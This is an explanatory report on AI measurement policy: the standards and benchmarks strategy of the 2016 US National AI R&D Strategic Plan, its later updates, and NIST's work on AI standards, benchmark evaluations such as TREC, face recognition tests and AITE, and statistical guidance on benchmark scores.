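# Standards and Benchmarks in the 2016 US National AI R&amp;D Strategic Plan, and NIST's Later Role

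## What Strategy 6 of the 2016 plan asked for

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, in which the National Science and Technology Council set priorities for the artificial intelligence (AI) research that the US government funds in federal laboratories and universities. Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015. The plan has seven "strategies", which range from long-term basic research to the supply of trained researchers. Strategy 6 covers how to measure whether an AI system works, how well it works, and whether it works better than another. This is close to the usual work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and NIST staff contributed to the plan from the start.

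The White House coordinates science policy across agencies through the National Science and Technology Council. On 15 June 2016, the council's new subcommittee on machine learning and AI, co-chaired by Ed Felten of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Michael Garris of NIST, ordered the plan from NITRD, the council's subcommittee for networking and computing research. NITRD formed a task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA. Garris also sat on the task force, and two NIST colleagues, KC Morris and Craig Schlenoff, helped to write, edit and review the text. Garris dated the drafting to between June and September in a set of slides titled *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, and NITRD dated the release to 12 October in its newsletter.

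### The terms

A technical standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Experts reach consensus on it, and a recognised body approves it. This happens in standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and ASTM International. Companies can usually ignore a standard unless a law or contract binds them to it.

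A metric is a defined quantity that describes how a system performs, such as its error rate. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule. Scoring requires ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct. In a face-matching test, the ground truth is which photographs show the same person. A testbed is a controlled environment in which people can try a system on realistic data or tasks. NIST (2019) listed metrics, benchmarks and testbeds among the tools that go with AI standards.

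The pieces depend on one another. Two companies can both report 95 per cent accuracy but mean different things if one tested on easy pictures and the other on hard ones. A benchmark gives them the same pictures and a standard test method gives them the same procedure, so another laboratory can repeat the result.

### Standards and benchmarks

Strategy 6 has four parts, and the first is a call for more standards, faster. The task force wanted them in ten areas:

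- software engineering: complexity, upkeep and security, and control of "emergent" behaviour that nobody designed in
- performance: accuracy, reliability, robustness, accessibility and scalability
- metrics: numbers for whatever affects performance or compliance
- safety: risk management and hazard analysis
- usability: effective, efficient and intuitive controls
- interoperability: interchangeable components, data and interfaces
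- security: the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information
- privacy: protection of information in processing, transit and storage
- traceability: a record of events, and care of the data
- domains: vocabularies and frameworks for particular fields

Most of this would suit any large software system. Emergent behaviour comes closest to being specific to AI. Bias and explainability are absent, though both appear later among the qualities the task force wanted metrics for. The strategy's one example of a finished standard was IEEE's P1872-2015, an ontology for robotics and automation. It sets out agreed terms and definitions and a systematic way of representing knowledge, so that people and robots can exchange information without ambiguity. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how well a robot performs.

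The second part of the strategy is benchmarks, which are used for grading. The task force valued them because they supply the measurements needed to write standards and check compliance, draw researchers towards deliberately chosen problems, and provide an objective record of progress. These uses require standard test procedures and metrics. The list of qualities to measure was ambitious: accuracy, complexity, trust and competency, risk and uncertainty, explainability, unintended bias, comparison with human performance, and economic impact. In many tasks, the ground truth is obvious for accuracy but not for explainability. The task force wrote that benchmarks must include methods for defining and assigning ground truth, but it offered none for the harder qualities.

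### The emergency robots

The plan's clearest example is NIST's set of standard test methods and performance metrics for emergency-response robots, which rescue services send in place of people. Different models go through the same procedure enough times to produce statistically significant data, which buyers can then use to compare the models.

Repetition matters because luck can produce a large gap between two robots over a few runs. Suppose robot A finishes a course in 9 of 10 runs and robot B in 6 of 10. The gap in success rates is 30 percentage points, but its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is √[(0.9 × 0.1)/10 + (0.6 × 0.4)/10], or about 18 points, so luck could easily explain the gap. If the rates stay the same over 90 runs each, the standard error falls to about 6 points. The gap is then five times the standard error, and a fire department has good reason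 to buy robot A.

Developers can use the same data to learn what their machines can do once deployed. NIST also used versions of the tests to challenge researchers in the RoboCup Rescue Robot League, a competition that emphasizes autonomy. It took the methods to ASTM International as well, whose homeland security committee was turning them into standards when the plan came out. Once a test is a standard, buyers anywhere can cite it by number instead of designing their own.

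The test method thus produced comparable data, the data led to a purchase, and the method became a published standard. It is unclear how far this sequence generalises, because results on a robot course are easy to judge. A robot either gets through or does not, and anyone watching can agree on which. Results are also easy to judge in the task force's other example in this part, a contest in which NIST and IEEE tested the agility of factory robots. The task force conceded that such efforts were "limited by being domain-specific" and called for more of them across a broader range of fields.

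### Testbeds and the AI community

The third part is about giving researchers access to the large amounts of data that only federal agencies hold, much of which is too sensitive to release. The task force proposed that agencies set up secured and curated testbeds where academic and industrial researchers could run their experiments. Other researchers with access could then check the models and methods. The task force left building the testbeds to "specific agencies" but did not name them.

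The fourth part covers who should help develop standards. As the task force acknowledged, industry and academia produce most new AI, so standards that government staff write alone would miss much of the expertise. It wanted government to lead and coordinate, users to state their needs, and developers to build trial implementations of draft standards and test them together before competing in the market. Its models were two long-running NIST programmes, the Text Retrieval Conference for search technology and the vendor tests for face recognition.

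Sending engineers to committee meetings and entering benchmark trials costs companies money, and the task force acknowledged that research organisations take part when they see significant benefit. It proposed using government procurement to encourage participation. If agencies write specific AI standards into their requests for proposals, firms must meet those standards to win the contract, and firms that expect to bid have a reason to help write them. This gives voluntary standards force without new regulation. Benchmarks offer a second incentive, because participants get training and test data they could not otherwise obtain, along with comparative scores that buyers can use.

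The argument is sound but limited, because it requires good AI standards to cite and enough buying power to influence suppliers, and the plan could supply neither. Few such standards existed in 2016. An agency can influence a robot maker that depends on public-safety sales much more easily than a company that sells mainly to consumers.

### A research plan or an order?

Strategy 6 names no lead agency, budget or deadline. It typically doesn't say who should do the work: standards "are needed", development "must be hastened", programmes "could be established". It uses good examples from NIST but assigns NIST no tasks. Implementation is left to the plan's first recommendation, which is that agencies should work through NITRD to develop a framework that takes account of each agency's mission, powers and budget. The recommendation adds that new funding programmes "may need to be established"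 and that NITRD, which had no working group dedicated to coordinating AI research, "should consider" forming one.

The National Science and Technology Council's plan was meant to guide agencies, not to give them orders. In its covering letter, dated 13 October 2016, NITRD co-chairs Bryan Biegel and James Kurose wrote that the plan sets a high-level framework and does not define research agendas for individual agencies. Agencies would keep pursuing their own priorities within their own budgets, while coordinating so that the whole portfolio matched the plan. The council also could not fund the plan itself, because only Congress can appropriate money.

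This answers the complaint for research, where a shared list of open problems is useful even if no one is told to solve them. It works less well for the rest of Strategy 6. Changing how agencies write requests for proposals and opening a secure testbed to outsiders are administrative tasks, and a research community's interest is not enough to get them done. Someone has to be responsible for them, and the plan did not say who.

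### The 2019 and 2023 updates

In September 2018 the Trump administration asked the public whether to revise the plan. Nearly 50 researchers, societies, companies and other parties replied. IBM (2018), for example, went through the seven strategies in order and proposed aims to add or modify. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2019), the update published that June, reports that no respondent asked the government to drop a strategy. This is mild evidence of support, because people who respond to a request about federal research funding seldom want less of it.

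The 2019 update kept almost all of the original wording and added a box of new text at the start of each strategy. The Biden administration's version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), revised the text substantially. Ten of the 27 people on its writing team came from NIST.

| Strategy 6 | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
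|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Four parts | 2016 text plus a new box | Rewritten, five parts |
| Areas in need of standards | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Measures that benchmarks provide | Quantitative | Quantitative | Quantitative, qualitative or mixed |
| Secure testbeds for outside researchers | Agencies "could" set up programmes | "Could" | "Should" |
| Emergency-robot tests | ASTM standards in preparation | ASTM standards in force | Absent |
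| AI standards in requests for proposals | Proposal | Same proposal | Same proposal |

According to the box added in 2019, work on AI standards had surged since 2016 and had outpaced new benchmarks, especially for trustworthiness. Tests of error rates and computing speed were plentiful by comparison. A sidebar on recent agency programmes supports this, since all of its entries for Strategy 6 concern NIST staff taking part in standards committees or explaining standards to other governments, and none is a new benchmark or testbed. The box also quotes Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, which explicitly assigned NIST a task, as the 2016 text had not.

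By then the first recommendation had also produced committees. A Select Committee of agency heads set direction, the subcommittee on machine learning and AI became responsible for implementing it, and a new working group of programme managers under NITRD coordinated research and reported spending. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who signed the 2019 letter, repeated that the plan did not define specific research agendas for agencies.

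The 2023 edition broadened what should be measured. In its list of areas for standards, it replaced "performance" with "functionality and trustworthiness" and added fairness and interpretability, flexibility, and international collaboration. It criticised judging AI on a few metrics such as accuracy, giving the example of a system that predicts maintenance needs, where repair times and equipment availability are more useful to an operator than the accuracy of each prediction. It called for benchmarks that test more than accuracy on data resembling the training data. It also proposed that the federal government check evaluations by independent researchers and collect them in a catalogue of approved tests. The fifth part of the strategy, new in this edition, covers auditing and monitoring AI systems in use, an area where the plan found many unresolved questions and too few trained people.

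Much of the 2016 language still survived. The sentence about developing standards faster and the call for benchmarks across more domains appear in all three editions, and the passage on procurement is almost unchanged from 2016. This repetition suggests that, after seven years, the drafters still regarded the procurement idea as something for the future. It does not prove that agencies did nothing, because the updates are not audits.

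The 2023 edition does list measures for judging agencies' progress on the plan. They cover spending, scholarships, joint programmes, the use of a planned national computing resource for researchers, and the number of federally supported testbeds in a NITRD inventory. Only the testbed count relates directly to Strategy 6. The list doesn't include the number of standards completed, benchmarks built, or requests for proposals that cite an AI standard.

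### The missing successor

The second Trump administration set out to replace the 2023 version of the plan. On 29 April 2025, NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2025) asked, on OSTP's behalf, how to rewrite it to secure American dominance in AI. Comments closed a month later, and the new plan was to cover the next three to five years (NITRD's notice of comments received, 2025). One commenter, the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), came close to the concerns of Strategy 6. Its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) recommended research that links the technical design of AI systems to their performance. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan made OSTP responsible for publishing the new research plan.

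By late August 2026, OSTP had not published a successor to the 2023 plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* mentions other documents it had released, including a report on science and a national security strategy for technology. The latter, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), meets a different legal requirement, from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and deals with research for military strength and homeland defence, though it is easy to mistake for the missing plan because it lists AI and autonomy among its critical technologies. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026), which reported on the strategy on 20 August 2026, noted that OSTP still owed an AI plan. The 2023 edition was therefore still the latest version of Strategy 6, and the administration had not yet set out its own research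 priorities for evaluation in a successor.

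## NIST's 2019 plan for federal work on AI standards

Strategy 6 had made no agency responsible for AI standards. *Executive Order 13859* (Trump, 2019) directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to issue a plan for how federal agencies should take part in developing AI standards and related tools. Trump signed the order on 11 February 2019, and the plan was due within 180 days, by 10 August. The order provided no new funding. NIST had to set out the government's priority needs for AI standards, identify the standards bodies that agencies should join to gain technical leadership roles for the United States, and describe the opportunities for and challenges to American leadership in the field.

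The result was NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019). On 1 May, NIST published a request for information on 18 topics, including where the United States was lagging and whether the government should keep letting the private sector lead. It received 97 comments. On 30 May, about 215 people attended a workshop at NIST in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and about 210 more watched online. Lynne Parker, who had led the 2016 task force and had since moved to OSTP, was one of the panellists. NIST released a draft on 2 July, and more than 40 organisations commented on it, according to the agency's announcement, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. NIST submitted the final plan on 9 August, a day before the deadline.

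### How the United States makes standards

Trump asked for a plan for "engagement" because American standards come mostly from the private sector. Federal agencies sit on standards committees alongside companies and universities. NIST described four jobs for agencies: telling committees what the government needs, contributing technical expertise, writing finished standards into policies and regulations, and citing them when they buy things.

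Congress endorsed this approach in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, and so did the White House's Office of Management and Budget in Circular A-119, its policy for agencies on voluntary consensus standards. The budget office reasoned that the government saves the cost of developing its own standards and pays less for goods, that companies have an incentive to write standards that serve national needs, and that agencies benefit from private expertise.

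An agency on a committee is therefore one member among many and cannot control how fast the committee works. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up jointly in October 2017. In August 2019, NIST listed three SC 42 documents as published, all about big data. The committee's standard on AI concepts and terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, was still a working draft and was not published until 2022.

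### Too early or too late

NIST argued that starting work on a standard too early or too late holds back innovation. If a committee starts too early, its members don't yet understand the technology well. The standard may not suit the technology as it develops, and companies that follow it can end up with a poor design. If the committee starts too late, the leading firms have already built products and infrastructure around their own methods. Those firms have little reason to change, and the standard fails in the market.

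This is a useful correction to Strategy 6, which mainly called for standards sooner, but it doesn't help an agency tell whether it is about to set a standard too early or too late. NIST recommended regular review and updating, which is a better remedy for early standards than for late ones, because a committee can revise a premature standard but can't easily displace an established product.

NIST came closest to a practical test of the timing of standards when it reviewed nine areas in which AI needed them. In all nine, committees were working on new standards or needed to start.

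| Area | Approved standards in August 2019 | NIST's view of readiness for further standards |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and terminology | Yes | More ready |
| Data and knowledge | Yes | More ready (data) |
| Human interaction | Yes | More ready |
| Metrics | Yes | More ready |
| Networking | Yes | More ready |
| Performance testing and reporting | Yes | More ready |
| Safety | Yes | Early stage |
| Risk management | Yes | Early stage |
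| Trustworthiness | None | Some aspects at an early stage |

The "yes" entries are generous because NIST counted standards that committees had written for other technologies. Its example for networking was a guide to wireless links for vehicles, and its example for risk management was an information security standard. Trustworthiness, the one area without an approved standard, covered accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security, some of which overlap with other rows. NIST acknowledged that people had limited ability to analyse the decisions of AI systems and measure their trustworthiness, which is a good reason for the lack of a standard.

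NIST put societal and ethical considerations in a separate table of "non-technical" standards, along with governance and privacy. The people it consulted broadly agreed that AI standards should take ethics into account, but NIST thought it was unclear how to do that, or whether the science was good enough yet.

### Levels of engagement and recommendations

NIST ranked an agency's possible involvement in a standard at four levels:

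- monitoring: following the work
- participating: commenting on drafts and making contributions, perhaps as an observer on the committee
- influencing: supplying expertise and building relationships with the main companies and foreign participants
- leading: convening the group, editing the standard or serving on the body's board

Under NIST's 2019 plan, an agency was supposed to work out how it would use AI, look for existing standards, and use them if they were good enough. It was supposed to help write new ones only if the existing ones fell short, and only after checking whether other agencies had the same need. This order is helpful because few agencies can lead standards work often. An editor has to keep working on a document until it is finished, while someone following a committee can do it part-time.

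NIST only partly answered Trump's request for a list of standards bodies to join. It listed the AI work of ISO, IEEE, ASTM and others in an appendix, but deliberately gave none of them priority. It argued that federal policy leaves that choice to each agency and that new standards efforts keep appearing. This is reasonable as policy, but it left agencies with only one or two people to spare without advice on which bodies to join.

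The plan ends with four recommendations to the federal government: improve agencies' knowledge of AI standards and coordinate their work; fund research on how to put trustworthiness into standards; expand partnerships with the private sector; and engage with other countries. The recommendations include 18 actions, and NIST suggested lead agencies for 10 of them. It also asked the White House subcommittee on machine learning and AI to appoint a standards coordinator, but set no deadlines. NIST suggested the Commerce Department as the lead for new benchmarks but named no lead for testbeds or for using AI standards in procurement, two of the tasks that had most needed one in 2016.

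### What came from Strategy 6 and what was new

Much of the material on measurement came directly from Strategy 6. NIST used the same three examples of its own work as the 2016 task force, in almost the same words: the Text Retrieval Conference, the emergency-robot tests and the factory-robot contest. The plan's entry on testbeds also repeats a quotation from the 2016 text about letting researchers experiment with real operational data. NIST also repeated an outdated statement that ASTM was still turning the robot tests into standards, although the June 2019 update of the research plan had already described those standards as in force.

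The overlap is unsurprising because, according to NIST, some of its text on tools came from discussions in the subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which had ordered the 2016 plan.

NIST weakened two of the practical ideas in Strategy 6. Instead of secure testbeds for sensitive data, it recommended better access to federal data already authorised for public use. This is easier to arrange but leaves out the data that researchers could not otherwise get. The 2016 task force had also wanted agencies to require specific AI standards in procurement, but NIST asked them to be "flexible" in their choice because both the technology and the standards were changing quickly. That flexibility helps agencies avoid buying products built to a bad standard, but it gives suppliers less reason to help improve the standards.

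The emphasis on American leadership was new. NIST warned that if Americans stayed away from standards committees, the results could exclude or disadvantage US companies. Without naming any country in that passage, it also warned that some governments managed standards centrally and used them to support their own industries, sometimes at the expense of open markets. It advised tracking foreign governments' standards strategies and working with like-minded countries.

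Trustworthiness also had a much larger place than in 2016, when Strategy 6 included trust and explainability in a long list of things to measure. The 2019 plan made trustworthiness its own area of standards and the subject of one of its four recommendations. The reason was partly commercial, since NIST expected people to adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

### What agencies carried out

The House Appropriations Committee asked for a progress report within 180 days of a spending law passed in December 2020. NIST dated its reply 1 March 2022, about eight months after the deadline. According to NIST's *Steps to Implement Recommendations Regarding "U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence"*, the White House subcommittee had created the post of AI standards coordinator and given it to Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Tabassi had been the public contact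 for the 2019 request for information. An AI Standards Coordination Working Group followed in April 2021. Agencies use it to share their needs and coordinate US government positions on draft standards.

Tabassi also sent agencies a questionnaire. Nearly all of them said that AI was relevant to their work, but overall their direct participation in AI standards was minimal, two and a half years after NIST had called for "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement". Some thought more involvement would be valuable but lacked the resources. Several had such different needs that coordination would be hard, and agencies consistently said they needed support from senior leaders. NIST gave no figures, so it is impossible to tell how many agencies took part in standards work. Still, agencies had little to gain by understating their own work, and the finding was a fairly candid one to send to Congress.

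Multiple respondents also pointed to needs that agencies shared, such as common contract language for AI purchases. Strategy 6 had included essentially the same procurement idea more than five years earlier.

The rest of the progress report is less convincing. NIST had started research on explainability, bias, security and users' trust, published several papers and held a series of workshops. It was still working with the government's personnel office on a career path for staff who specialise in AI standards. It listed no new benchmark or testbed. It counted American support for the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, as international engagement. OECD members had adopted those principles before NIST finished its 2019 plan, so the principles can hardly be a result of the plan. NIST also announced a year-long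 study of China's role in international standards bodies over the previous decade.

The working group was still coordinating agencies in 2026. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of NIST slides from March 2026, lists 15 projects or series to which the agency was contributing, mostly in SC 42. They include metrics for language tasks, the reliability of AI systems, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The slides mark NIST as editor of one, a common format for reporting AI incidents, and that role counts as leading under the 2019 plan. The other 14 show that NIST staff were active across the field, but not how much influence they had.

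In the same slides, NIST sorted topics by how ready they were for standards. The lowest group, topics that still needed significant foundational work, included explainability and the design of human-AI interaction for decision-making. Explainability had also been at an early stage in 2019, but NIST had then considered human interaction one of the readier areas. Although the categories are not identical, this suggests that the 2019 readiness judgements were sometimes too optimistic.

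### The zero drafts pilot

In March 2025 NIST launched a pilot project to speed up the development of AI standards. NIST said people it had consulted repeatedly told it that AI standards were needed quickly and required expertise from many people who don't usually take part in standards work. These needs are hard to meet together because more participants normally slow a committee down. NIST therefore planned to do much of the consultation before the committee starts, then give it a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that is as complete as possible.

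The process has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which matter most and what each standard should cover.
2. It picks a topic and publishes an outline.
3. After comments on the outline, it writes a first full draft.
4. It revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

Commenters can send an email or join a listening session that another organisation hosts. Either is much cheaper than sending an engineer to committee meetings, a cost that Strategy 6 had recognised as an obstacle. But commenters have a say only until NIST submits the draft. NIST intends to send both of its first drafts to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose the project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. After that, the usual consensus process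 applies, and NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

NIST offered four topics and chose two, one of which is test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), its umbrella term for checking an AI system. NIST published the outline for this topic in July 2025 as *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), and much of it distinguishes the four terms. Evaluation, the broadest term, means judging how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure.

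Suppose a hospital buys software to summarise patients' notes. The supplier verifies that each summary is under 200 words and arrives within five seconds, as the contract requires. The hospital validates the software by checking whether its doctors can safely use the summaries on a ward round. The software could pass the supplier's check and still fail the hospital's. Only the hospital can validate it properly, because the supplier doesn't know how its wards work.

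The outline leaves specific test methods to an appendix. NIST argued that the field was moving too fast to standardise them, that formally proving a large model's behaviour is generally not feasible, and that many results will be probabilities. This follows the 2019 warning about premature standards. The document is also very different from the robot tests praised in Strategy 6. Two laboratories could both follow the framework and still run different tests and get scores that can't be compared. NIST's position is not quite consistent, because its March 2026 slides listed TEVV methods and metrics as urgently needed and ready for standardisation.

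The other draft concerns what developers should publish about their datasets and models, and is more concrete because it includes templates for them to fill in. In September 2025, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) dropped an earlier idea of covering whole AI systems (models together with the software around them). Researchers had studied system documentation less, and NIST did not think it was ready. The outline also covers the risks of openness. Test results can help buyers decide whether a model is suitable, but they can also help people who want to misuse it, and details of the data may reveal a product in development to competitors.

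The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026. It was the pilot's first full draft, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards work. Comments were open until 16 September, and NIST described the next revision as "possibly final".

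At the end of July 2026, NIST had submitted neither draft to a standards body and still described submission as a future step. A year after the TEVV outline, it had not published a full TEVV draft. It appears not to have submitted either draft by early December. The pilot had taken 16 months to produce one public draft, and the formal process had not begun. The pilot may still save time overall if SC 42 can finish a nearly complete text much faster than one it writes from scratch, but no one has yet tested this with a zero draft.

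## How NIST builds benchmarks and tests AI models

NIST needs a committee's agreement to turn a draft into an international standard, but it can run a test whenever it has data, staff and willing participants. It began testing in the late 1960s with automatic fingerprint identification. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, the agency has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, mostly for accuracy and robustness. The 2016 task force used two of NIST's evaluation programmes, for search engines and face recognition, as its models for working with industry.

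### The Text Retrieval Conference

NIST and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to compare search methods on large collections of text. NIST gives every participant the same documents, which in the early years were mostly news articles and government papers. It also gives them the same topics, each describing information someone wants to find. Participants run their own software and send back a ranked list of documents for each topic.

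Nobody can read several hundred thousand documents for every topic to set the ground truth, so NIST merges the top of each participant's list, typically the first 100 documents, into a pool. A human assessor reads the whole pool and marks each document as relevant or not. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. Pooling saves a great deal of labour, but it can penalise a later system that finds relevant documents all the original participants missed.

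Assessors also disagree about relevance. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (1998), Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested how much this matters by having other assessors judge the same documents. The sets of documents that two assessors marked as relevant overlapped by less than half. Using different assessors' judgments changed the systems' scores but hardly changed their ranking. A benchmark can therefore rank systems fairly even when people disagree about the right answers, which is encouraging for measuring the harder qualities in Strategy 6, such as explainability.

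NIST publishes the scores in the conference proceedings and releases the topics and judgments so that others can use them later. It doesn't let participants advertise their results, so a bad score does less harm to a company.

In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), the research institute RTI International estimated that search researchers gained $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar NIST and its partners spent on the programme, partly because they didn't have to build their own test collections. RTI also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. That figure is much less certain because it depends on how search would have developed without TREC, which nobody could observe.

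### The face recognition tests

The Defense Department began the first large face recognition tests in 1993, and NIST later took them over. Federal agencies supply the photographs, such as visa portraits and police mugshots. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, so the developers never see the test images. For ground truth, NIST uses the agencies' identity records, which link photographs of the same person. NIST publishes the error rates under each developer's name, and buyers can use them to choose a product.

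A face recognition system can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person. A stricter threshold reduces the first error and increases the second, so a fair comparison has to hold one error rate fixed. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips and colleagues, 2007) reports that, with false matches fixed at 1 in 1,000, the best systems missed 79 per cent of true matches in 1993, 54 per cent in 1997, 20 per cent in 2002 and 1 per cent in 2006. The tests did not all use the same images, and some of the fall came from better photographs.

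Accuracy continued to improve. In 2018, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST tested searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs. The best software failed to find the right person in 0.2 per cent of searches, down from 4 per cent in 2014. A year later, the same team found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. This difference was not visible in the overall error rate, and NIST could measure it only because the agencies' records included country of birth or race.

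These tests can't show how much of the progress NIST caused, since face recognition also benefited from machine learning advances unrelated to NIST. But they gave buyers a trustworthy comparison, and developers had a strong commercial reason to take part.

### Contamination

Keeping test data secret matters more for language models than it did for early search engines. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, which can include a public benchmark and its answers. A model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

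A model's benchmark score can overstate its ability if some of the questions were in its training data. For example, a model that can answer 60 per cent of new questions would score about 68 per cent if it had memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark (20 points from memory, plus 60 per cent of the other 80). According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), leakage and contamination are the most important and difficult problems in evaluating generative AI. The paper recommends learning from AI competitions, whose organisers have long had to stop entrants from cheating.

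NIST's face tests already had a good defence in sequestered data, which the evaluator keeps and developers never see. But outsiders can't inspect the questions either, so they have to trust the evaluator to find mistakes in the answers.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST extended this approach to other tasks through the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how well leading models perform the task. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests and treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government information that is not secret.

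The road map has four phases. NIST will accept a very limited number of tests and models in the first, a small number in the second and a large number in the third, and will keep expanding in the fourth. NIST eventually aims for hundreds of tasks and a fully automated system. It set no dates for the phases because progress depends on its capacity and the number of participants.

All three of the first tasks require a model to interpret images. The quantum task concerns quantum dots, tiny structures that hold individual electrons and that researchers currently adjust largely by intuition and trial and error. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each test, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gave these scores for one unnamed model in August 2026:

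| Area | What the model must do | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Estimate the probability that an image shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Genomics | Decide whether a set of reported genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show evidence of a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of false alarms and misses | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

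The model did worse than chance on the genomics task. The measure gives equal weight to two kinds of error, wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a set of variants, so tossing a coin for every answer would score 0.5. The model was an open-source example from autumn 2025, so its score is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also cautions against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, because the programme still has so few of them.

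AITE only partly meets the 2016 plan's request for secure testbeds, because NIST runs researchers' models on the data and returns scores rather than letting researchers work with the data themselves. This protects the data better but makes it harder for researchers to find out why a model failed. NIST may also find it harder to attract participants than it did for face recognition, where a good score could help a company win a government contract. AITE is voluntary, and a company that sells general-purpose models has less to gain from a good result on quantum dots.

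NIST also works with companies that build their own benchmarks. In October 2026, the AI data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark through a partnership with CAISSI, NIST's centre for testing frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

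### Guidance for other evaluators

NIST can test only a small fraction of the AI systems in use, so it also advises others on how to test them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of its guide AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The voluntary guide covers tests of language models in which software grades the answers. Its main readers are technical staff at companies that develop, use or independently test AI.

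The draft presents its practices in the order of an evaluation. The evaluator first defines what the test is meant to measure and picks a suitable benchmark, considering the risk of contamination. Next, the evaluator chooses the prompts, the number of attempts at each question and other settings, runs the test and checks for bugs. Finally, the evaluator accounts for statistical uncertainty, shares the details and data, and limits claims to what the results support.

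Some of these choices conflict. Giving every model the same prompt treats them alike, but it can make some look worse than they are because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addresses this problem in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that builds on NIST's draft and was written by government bodies from ten members, including the United States. The guide recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but choosing whether to use the same prompts based on the purpose of the evaluation. To measure the most a model can do, an evaluator should look for the prompt that suits it best.

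Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. The network still cited the initial draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

### What a score of 80 per cent means

A benchmark score can describe how well a model did on a particular set of questions or how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues called the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

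If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 160 of 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 per cent, with no margin of error, because another run would give the same result. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the model's generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across that larger set, is uncertain, because another sample might have been easier or harder. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 80 plus or minus 5.5 points.

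The difference can affect comparisons between models. Suppose a second model, which also never varies its answers, gets 166 questions right. It beats the first model on 16 questions and loses to it on 10. It is 3 points better on this benchmark, but its estimated lead on all similar questions is 3 points plus or minus about 5, so the first model could be better on those. NIST found pairs of real models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

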